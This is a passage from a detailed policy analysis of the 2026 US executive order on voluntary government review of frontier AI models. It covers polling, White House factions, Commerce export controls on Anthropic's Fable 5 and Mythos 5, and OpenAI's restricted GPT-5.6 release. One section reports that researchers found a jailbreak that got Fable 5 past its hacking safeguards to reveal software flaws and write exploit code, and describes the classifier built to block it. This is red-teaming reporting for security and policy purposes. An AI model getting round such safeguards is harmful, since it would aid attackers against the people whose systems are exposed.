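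| ARI | 8–10 May | 750 Republican voters | 77% for government testing before release |
| Fox News, in Balara | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | 89% for independent review before release, 80% for a federal power to block a risky system |

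Polls by advocacy groups and by independent pollsters both found support for testing, so the sponsors' interests can't explain all of it. The wording probably raised some of the figures. ARI asked people how worried they were that terrorists or hostile governments might exploit advanced AI before asking whether they supported testing. It also described testing as a plan Trump was considering, which could have made Republicans more favourable.

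The Institute for Family Studies also presented vetting as a White House proposal, and 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported it, 11 points lower than the share of Trump voters. When it asked about safety testing without mentioning the White House, the two groups supported it equally. Trump voters' strong support for vetting in these polls may therefore have come partly from their support for Trump.

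ARI also asked Republican voters to choose between kinds of testing. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% thought companies should test voluntarily and 12% wanted models released without prior testing. Most of these voters were closer to Bannon's position than to the draft order. However, the poll's voluntary option differed somewhat from the May draft, since it seems to have meant testing by companies rather than by the government.

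The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, deliberately described federal oversight to 1,007 likely voters in eight different ways for *The AI Safety Majority*, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest, though still a majority, for national security testing of the most capable models, which is roughly what the May draft offered. That figure is well below the results that advocates of testing were quoting in May.

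The Fox News poll is the most useful check on the Future of Life Institute's poll because it was taken at about the same time and reported Republicans' answers separately. But it asked voters to choose between two broad priorities and did not ask them about reviewing models. Slightly more of the same voters gave a great deal of responsibility for AI to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

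It is harder to tell how much people cared or knew about the issue. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies, but 35% were unsure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Four of the six polls in the table finished before 21 May, so they cannot show what voters thought of the cancellation.

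The worry predated Mythos, since Annenberg's researchers finished their survey more than two weeks before Anthropic announced the model. It had not faded by October, when 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Politico in May that Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that Trump, whose poll numbers were falling, might soon try "AI populism".

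### Criticism and defence of how Trump decided

Frazier and Rozenshtein cited the Washington saying that policy is personnel, and said the cancellation suggested that policy was also personal. They warned against dismissing the cancellation as ordinary White House disorder, because they expected the next three years to be decisive for AI and thought the administration had no reliable way to settle its disagreements on AI. Until it had one, they argued, American policy would depend on whomever Trump had spoken to last.

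White House officials had spent weeks negotiating over the text and briefing people outside the government. But nobody seems to have made sure that Trump agreed with the most disputed provision, the 90-day access period, before inviting the guests. If the drafters had taken that disagreement to him a week earlier, he could have settled it in private.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy for a Democratic-led Senate committee, blamed competing factions inside the administration. "I think this whiplash is because we're seeing these fractures," she told Binkley and O'Brien. If she was right, a better procedure would have spared the White House some embarrassment but would not have ended the dispute. Before the cancellation, Schiff had similarly called national AI policy a "bit wishy-washy" and doubted that there was a consistent federal strategy.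 Axios warned that further delay would leave more time for infighting, but Trump signed a revised text within two weeks.

Ball is difficult to place in this argument. He and Frazier had earlier called in Lawfare for a "kick the tires" period for new models, and Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the review in the May draft as similar. But Ball also objected to secret tests and thresholds, and in June he opposed the signed version. He may have wanted early testing but disliked how the administration proposed to do it.

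The anonymous source who told Axios that the order was unnecessary defended the cancellation most bluntly. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead in AI or approve a text that was not ready. Some of his critics accepted part of this reasoning. Booth called testing the most capable models a "reasonable idea", but said it could have a "very large cost to innovation and speed of development" if reviews took too long. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that someone could sincerely think early government access added too little security to justify slower development.

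Trump also had a reasonable case for postponing. A president who has doubts about an order on the morning of the ceremony should not sign it just because his guests are on their way. The version he signed in June had a shorter access period that more of the industry accepted. This doesn't excuse his staff for letting the doubts surface so late, or Trump for leaving the companies to guess which provisions he wanted to change.

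## How the order was revived and signed on 2 June

"This isn't canceled, it's postponed," a senior White House official behind the order told Politico a week after the cancelled ceremony, as quoted in Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. The official said a clause might change, or Trump might hear the case again and find it logical. But another official, quoted in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, said the administration was "back to the drawing board". The first official's prediction was more accurate. Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after he had called off the ceremony, and the text had hardly changed.

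### Three camps in the White House

In a Politico article of 28 May, *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction*, Nerozzi and Cai divided Trump's advisers into three camps. They relied on two senior White House officials who spoke anonymously.

David Sacks wanted the lightest rules because he feared that anything that slowed American companies would help China catch up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, wanted tighter barriers around models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of American models. One official called the two men "AI hawks". Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted roughly what the May draft offered, with companies voluntarily giving the government a first look at new models. Bessent mainly feared an attack on the banks, and he had persuaded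 Wiles to take that risk seriously.

Sacks and Hegseth therefore had the same rival in mind but drew opposite conclusions. Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the administration still had not decided, when Trump signed the order, whether to race ahead of China with as few rules as possible, take control of AI for military advantage, or deal first with the worst risks. These options match the three camps fairly well.

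The camps were less uniform than their labels suggest. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* quotes an official who thought Wiles "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". Hegseth had been open about his disdain for Anthropic, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes, so it is hard to tell how much of his position was about China and how much about the company. Michael, according to one of WIRED's sources, cared more about getting the Pentagon early access to new models than about the order, and the Pentagon played a secondary role in writing it. The official who described the camps to Politico also defended the draft at length, and may have had reasons to present its supporters as the moderates.

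Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was "caught in the middle", the second official said. He was trying to write an order that would satisfy the industry and still protect the government, while Sacks wanted less and Hegseth wanted more. TechCentral.ie, citing Politico's source, reported that his office asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing the text and did not send the draft through the normal review by other agencies. This secrecy may be one reason the disagreements came to a head so late. Cai and colleagues reported that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly on the draft, in an article that carried Cairncross's photograph.

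Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick belonged to none of the camps. Two people told WIRED that he had played little part in the order despite his interest in the subject, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. His officials had pushed hard in early May to keep the testing at Commerce. But the draft did not change CAISI's agreements with developers, so he had less at stake in whether Trump signed it.

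### From 22 May to 2 June

Wiles, who did not usually handle AI policy day to day, led the effort to revive the order, working with Bessent and Cairncross. Bessent had better contacts in the industry, and one of Axios' sources said companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor". In the weeks around the cancellation, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives to look for a way forward.

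Bessent also needed an order for his dealings with China. He expected to lead talks with China about a similar cross-border framework, but WIRED reports that these were on hold until the administration settled its policy at home. It would have been awkward to ask China for commitments on reviewing powerful models just after Trump had refused to sign a voluntary scheme for American ones.

Sacks was still arguing the other side in public. In the last week of May, he wrote on X that Trump understood that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". He blamed state legislatures and "woke politicians in DC" for putting up hurdles, and did not mention that the latest proposal had come from Trump's chief of staff.

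The companies' advice was more mixed than accounts of an industry campaign to kill the order suggest. Several AI executives told WIRED that they might not be ready to share a model as much as 90 days before its release. But executives at several of the largest companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. The two positions are compatible if the executives objected to the length of the access period and not to the scheme itself.

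One administration official told WIRED, "Resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes." Aides had told some companies that they expected him to approve a framework eventually, but could not say when.

Officials worked on the order over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, and on Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting about it, which Sacks joined by telephone. Trump also took part, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites Politico. The order's supporters could now hear Sacks make his case to the president, as they could not on the morning of 21 May. Senior aides argued that the administration could not delay indefinitely, and Trump gave his approval that night, on the understanding that enough of the industry could accept 30 days.

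The last steps were hurried. Axios reported that aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, when some people in the industry still believed negotiations were going on. By 12:48 p.m. Pompilio had published an article on the signed order. Trump signed it without a ceremony or executives beside him. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, could not immediately tell how the text differed from the one Trump had rejected.

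WIRED's sources presented the signing as a victory for Wiles. They included two officials familiar with the process, who may well have been on her side, so their account of how aides persuaded Trump deserves some caution. The sequence of events is better supported, since Axios and Politico also reported the Monday discussion.

### The two texts compared

Readers can easily check the differences because Gizmodo printed the whole May draft, and on 5 June the Federal Register published the text signed at the White House as Executive Order 14409.

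| Part | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, purpose | Promote AI innovation and security by working with the private sector | Same |
| Section 2, cyber defence | Six instructions to agencies, due in 30 or 60 days, including the clearinghouse and the hiring of specialists | Same instructions and deadlines |
| Section 3, officials the agencies must consult | The White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, the science adviser and the director of NIST | Same, but with the commerce secretary added, acting through the director of NIST |
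| Section 3(a), the test | Classified, with the NSA director making the determination | Same |
| Section 3(b), government access | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Section 3(b), trusted partners | Developers may choose them together with the government | Same |
| Section 3(c), licensing | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting | Same |
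| Section 4, criminal law | Give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI | Same |
| Section 5, general provisions | No new rights, no change to agencies' existing legal authority | Same |

The remaining edits are clerical. For example, the drafters changed "U.S. Government" to "Federal Government" in one place and corrected a list that had two items numbered (ii).

Adding Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed little in law, because NIST is part of his department and the consultation still goes through NIST's director. But it did give him a formal claim to be asked about the test and the framework. The order still doesn't mention CAISI. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought the order could leave companies unsure which agency to work with, and on what. Her comments appear in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a collection by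 her, Bansal and colleagues.

Some provisions that analysts noticed in June were already in the May draft. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes the White House chief of staff's role as a sign that the administration was putting political expertise ahead of technical expertise. The May draft gave her the same role. In both texts, agencies consult her through the national cyber director, so the provision may not give her much more influence than she already had. The Washington Times described the instruction to hire cybersecurity specialists as new, but it was section 2(f) of the draft.

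Some outlets made a more serious mistake by describing the May draft as compulsory. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the June order stopped well short of the "90-day mandatory testing" in the earlier version. WIRED wrote that the earlier proposal would have required companies to provide access, and Axios referred to "stricter requirements". The published draft contradicts all three. It calls for agencies to design a "voluntary framework", and its clause against licensing is identical to the one Trump signed. CSIS correctly describes the draft as voluntary, as does Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

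The reporters may have confused the published draft with an earlier one, since officials had considered compulsory early access before dropping the idea in May. The contrast also suited the administration because it made Trump's change of mind look like the result of a large concession.

The White House had changed little in the order, and it did not draw attention to this. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, highlights the clause against licensing but omits the 30-day limit, the one change that mattered to companies. It also doesn't mention the NSA, and it describes the classified test as something "against which industry may assess their models". Under the order, however, the agencies assess the models and the NSA director makes the determination.

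### Whether Sacks had won

In his post on X that day, Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer". He also repeated the officials' understanding that the order would cover only a leap like Mythos. NewsBusters quotes him as excluding "incremental version numbers of existing models", such as the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Neither the signed order nor the draft contains such a limit. The White House science office supported a weaker version of Sacks's claim. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on X, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. That statement doesn't rule out reviewing most new models from the leading companies.

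Sacks conceded in his post that the scheme could grow beyond its purpose, but he did not believe Trump would let it become a licensing regime. That did not address the fear of what a later president might do, which Sacks himself had reportedly raised in May.

A source told Axios that Sacks had secured three concessions: the shorter period, a voluntary framework when others were pushing for a mandatory one, and an agreement to cover only advanced models. Only the first appears as a difference between the texts. The source's account does not establish whether Sacks had already won the other two before 21 May. He may instead have stopped an attempt in the last days of May to make the scheme compulsory, which would not be visible in the signed order.

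Observers disagreed about who had won. Politico called the order "the AI industry's latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought it only a minor win for the industry. Cooksey wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* treats the signing as a crushing defeat for opponents of regulation.

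They were comparing the order with different alternatives. The industry's only visible gain in the text over the May draft was a shorter access period. It had done very well compared with the approval process that Kevin Hassett had likened to the FDA's. But anyone who had hoped on 21 May that there would be no order at all had lost within two weeks.

Transformer argues that the order was inevitable because sufficiently capable models force governments to respond on national security grounds, whatever officials think of regulation. The administration's change of position lends the argument some support. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" a few weeks later, yet their administration now wanted to see models before the public did. But "inevitable" is too strong, because Trump could have relied on CAISI's existing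 agreements, as he in effect did for 12 days.

### Companies and critics

The leading companies welcomed the order. Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. OpenAI and Google also called it an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", which fits the company's earlier request for national testing requirements.

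The companies had little to lose by supporting the order. Most of them already shared unreleased models with CAISI, and CSIS doubted that the order would change much about how they dealt with the government. Ferren expected them to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". The same day, Anthropic announced that it was giving another 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, more than twice the number of companies in the expansion that the White House had opposed in April.

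Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, objected that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reports. On the text alone, he had a strong case about AI developers, who could ignore the order without breaking any law. But he didn't address its instructions on cyber defence, which federal agencies had to follow and which might do more for the public than an early look at a model.

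Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the order from the other direction, calling it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and dismissing its "voluntarism" as a fiction. In his view, open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control AI, possibly including what models may say. The June order does not go that far, because its test covers only hacking ability. His complaint about open-endedness is harder to answer, because the order leaves so much to officials working in secret.

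Other libertarian critics focused on the NSA. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote that a company could decline to join the program but could not refuse to have its model designated as covered (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). A customer or another agency might treat that designation as a warning. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction". He still thought giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

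Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (*Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2026). He called the order a rehash of Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan bills and provisions his committee had passed three years in a row. The comparison with Biden's order is only partly fair, because that order required developers to report to the government and Trump's did not. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had long played down the risks of AI, now urged Congress to "address catastrophic risk", Transformer noted.

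John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, had a more practical objection. The scheme resembles how security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. But the maker learns from such a warning what to fix, he told Bloomberg, while early access to a model isn't "directly actionable" in the same way. Like Dean Ball, he asked what the government meant to do with a model in 30 days. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) carries the report.

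The Atlantic Council's experts gave different answers. Raul Brens Jr. saw the period as a buffer in which hospitals, utilities and others could prepare, but wondered whether it was long enough. He noted that the government had taken about two months to produce a coordinated response to Mythos, and that the order allowed half that time for each new model. Jen Roberts thought that, over time, the NSA's tests would show the government how much damage the best models could do in an attack, before the public had access to them. She expected this to give the United States a significant intelligence advantage and to influence how it attacked other countries' networks and defended its own.

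## How government review worked in practice from June to December 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, his commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at officials' request. The agencies had not yet finished designing the voluntary scheme at either point.

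### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

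Americans could still have used both models lawfully. But the letter took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Reuters later obtained a copy, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites its report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to point out several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

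Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It said every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release anything.

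The government has not published its evidence, so only Anthropic's side of this comparison is public. If the comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Officials still had a reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the hacking capabilities the government wanted to restrict. A small gap in those safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one.

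Anthropic had also already done much of what the June order invited developers to do. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AISI, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department still acted three days after the release.

### An old power put to a new use

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally does this by publishing rules, but it can also tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Trade lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese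 buyers, often before issuing a public rule.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

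The firm's lawyers found that the letter took new positions. The department seemed to be treating an AI model itself as controlled technology, when earlier rules had dealt with model weights. It also treated remote access as an export. Fable 5 customers send questions to Anthropic-controlled computers and get answers back, without ever receiving the model. The department had taken the view that this kind of access to software is not an export in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power to do so.

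The third novelty was that the letter required licences worldwide, whereas the military intelligence rule is tied to named countries. Even a Canadian hospital needed one. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but called the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the courts may never rule on whether it had.

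### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used.

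On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that he was withdrawing the controls on both models after reviewing "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

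Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to help officials test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply computing power for government research, and take part in the clearinghouse that the June order had created.

Most of these are things the June order invited companies to do voluntarily. Anthropic presented them as building on nearly two years of cooperation. But when Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. At least some of the promises therefore look like conditions for getting the models back.

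Just Security noted early speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That explanation became less plausible two weeks later, when officials turned their attention to OpenAI.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies first

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, since before Anthropic lost access to its own models. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser had asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

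A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. The day before, Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios, paraphrasing its source, wrote that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved the model".

OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. About 20 companies got access, and the government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers only to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that officials chose the partners or just that they had seen the list.

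OpenAI objected to the process, writing that it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The company agreed to the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release while the agencies finished the framework that Trump had ordered. Axios reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would have to approve each customer. OpenAI also maintained that the model fell short of its own "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on Chrome and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete attack by itself.

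CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would open the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that it did. Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth", and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made many changes during the process.

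The timing of the release followed the June order fairly closely. The government had the model for about a month before the partners got it, and the partners had it for 13 days before the public did. But the participants were different from those named in the order, which leaves out CAISI, the body that did the testing, and gives the commerce secretary only a right to be consulted.

A White House official objected when the source familiar with the talks called the outcome a "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

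### The 30-day and 60-day deadlines

Meanwhile, the agencies were carrying out the June order's instructions. Those with a 30-day limit were due on 2 July, and those with a 60-day limit on 1 August.

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA: protect civilian agencies' systems | 2 July | A directive on faster patching, issued on 10 June |
| Treasury: form the clearinghouse | 2 July | Gold Eagle, set up in July |
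| Treasury, NSA and CISA: build the classified test and set the threshold | 1 August | Not mentioned in the White House's statement of 3 August |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA: design the voluntary framework | 1 August | A seven-page document dated 31 July, which the White House has not published |

On 3 August an official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official's statement did not cover the classified test, so it is uncertain whether the NSA had one ready.

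The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed at the meetings told Axios that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review the models together, with no single office in charge.

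This description is broader than the June order, which bases the threshold on hacking ability alone. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The sources may have been summarising loosely, or the drafters may have wanted room to review other dangers. A company would have needed to know which was true to work out whether its next model qualified.

No official list of participants is public. Anthropic had promised the government early access in June, and OpenAI had said it was helping to develop the framework, so both were probably taking part in some form. Axios' sources expected the scheme to leave out many developers with less advanced models, and Semafor reported industry concern that companies the White House had not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials were keeping the framework's text private but had told AI companies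 that they would hold a public event to promote it later in August.

### The records the government withheld

Trump's order required the agencies to classify the test, but it did not require them to keep the framework secret. The White House official told Axios on 3 August that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. Three sources told Axios that only companies taking part in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

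Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had polled Republicans in May, called the framework a "rulebook" for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it, according to Fortune. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

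The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal documents unless one of nine exemptions applies. It then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. Protect Democracy wanted the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies could join Gold Eagle, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes.

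On Friday 30 October, the national cyber director's office replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office withheld them despite the September agreement.

In a FOIA case, the government usually has to list the records it is withholding and explain why. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes that list, which includes the framework itself, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified national security information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations or privileged advice.

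The first and third of these reasons are hard to reconcile with what officials had done in August. The White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified, though the government may have classified all or part of it since. Officials had also gone through the finished framework with several companies, so it is an odd example of internal deliberation. A judge could still accept the claims for some of the text.

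Another entry is a seven-page draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. So White House staff were still working on a draft, including questions about officials' legal authority, three days after Trump called off the signing.

### A stalled plan for a self-regulatory body

Some officials wanted to replace this arrangement with a more permanent one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

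*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* traces how quickly the idea spread (Thomas, 2026). Thomas proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April, Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. By the end of that month Bessent also supported the idea. Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for the experts' salaries and computing. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, usually bitter rivals, praised the plan, as did Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

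The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information, which ran the story under the headline *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft probably dates from the summer, when Bessent and Hassabis were promoting the idea.

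Such an order would have faced the same legal limit as the 2 June order. FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Trump could have encouraged AI companies to set up a similar body, but without a new law he could not have made them join or obey it.

### The case for calling it licensing

In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest argument that review had become compulsory in practice. He returned to it in Lawfare on 13 October.

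His August article argued that by that summer the administration was acting as a licensing authority for the most powerful AI models, without a law from Congress. It was setting the standards a model had to meet, deciding who could have it early, and deciding when the public could buy it. He accepted that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that the steps together did. In his view, export controls against one company served as a threat to the others, so a "request" to OpenAI two weeks later had the force of an order.

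Conner thought the secrecy made this worse. Someone applying for an ordinary licence can read the rules and challenge a refusal in court. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to its text. He had earlier warned that a president could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's, or hold up a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offered these as hypothetical examples of what the system would allow.

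People who disagree with Conner about most regulation reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same charge on 26 June. Adam Thierer called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more burdensome than anything from Biden. An article in Lawfare added that a company that sells to the federal government sees "voluntary" differently.

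### The case against

The White House replied that companies remained free to release what they liked. That was legally correct for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had received no export-control letter and would have broken no rule by launching on its planned date. It agreed to wait, so nobody found out what officials would have done if it had refused.

Fear also can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. It had been working with the administration on the release before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and it had publicly supported national testing requirements in May. One of Axios' sources denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general and attributed the request to this one model's power.

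Conner's two main examples also date from June, before the framework existed. They are strong evidence of how officials behaved without an agreed procedure, but weaker evidence of how the finished one works. Restricting one company's models for 18 days and another's for 13 is also quite different from the drug approval process that Hassett had used as a comparison.

Anthropic's case is the easiest to classify. Between 12 and 30 June, the company literally needed a licence before foreigners could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which in practice kept the models from nearly everyone. The GPT-5.6 case falls between a request and a condition. The official's denial is hard to reconcile with reports that the government approved each of the first customers and that Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to have approved the model. There isn't enough public information to classify the months since August,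 and the administration is responsible for that because it has withheld the records that would help.

### The June order or older powers

If the government in effect introduced licensing, it did not get the legal authority from the June order. Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 law and existing regulations, so he could have sent it even if Trump had never signed an order. As Just Security notes, courts would have blocked any permit system based on the order alone.

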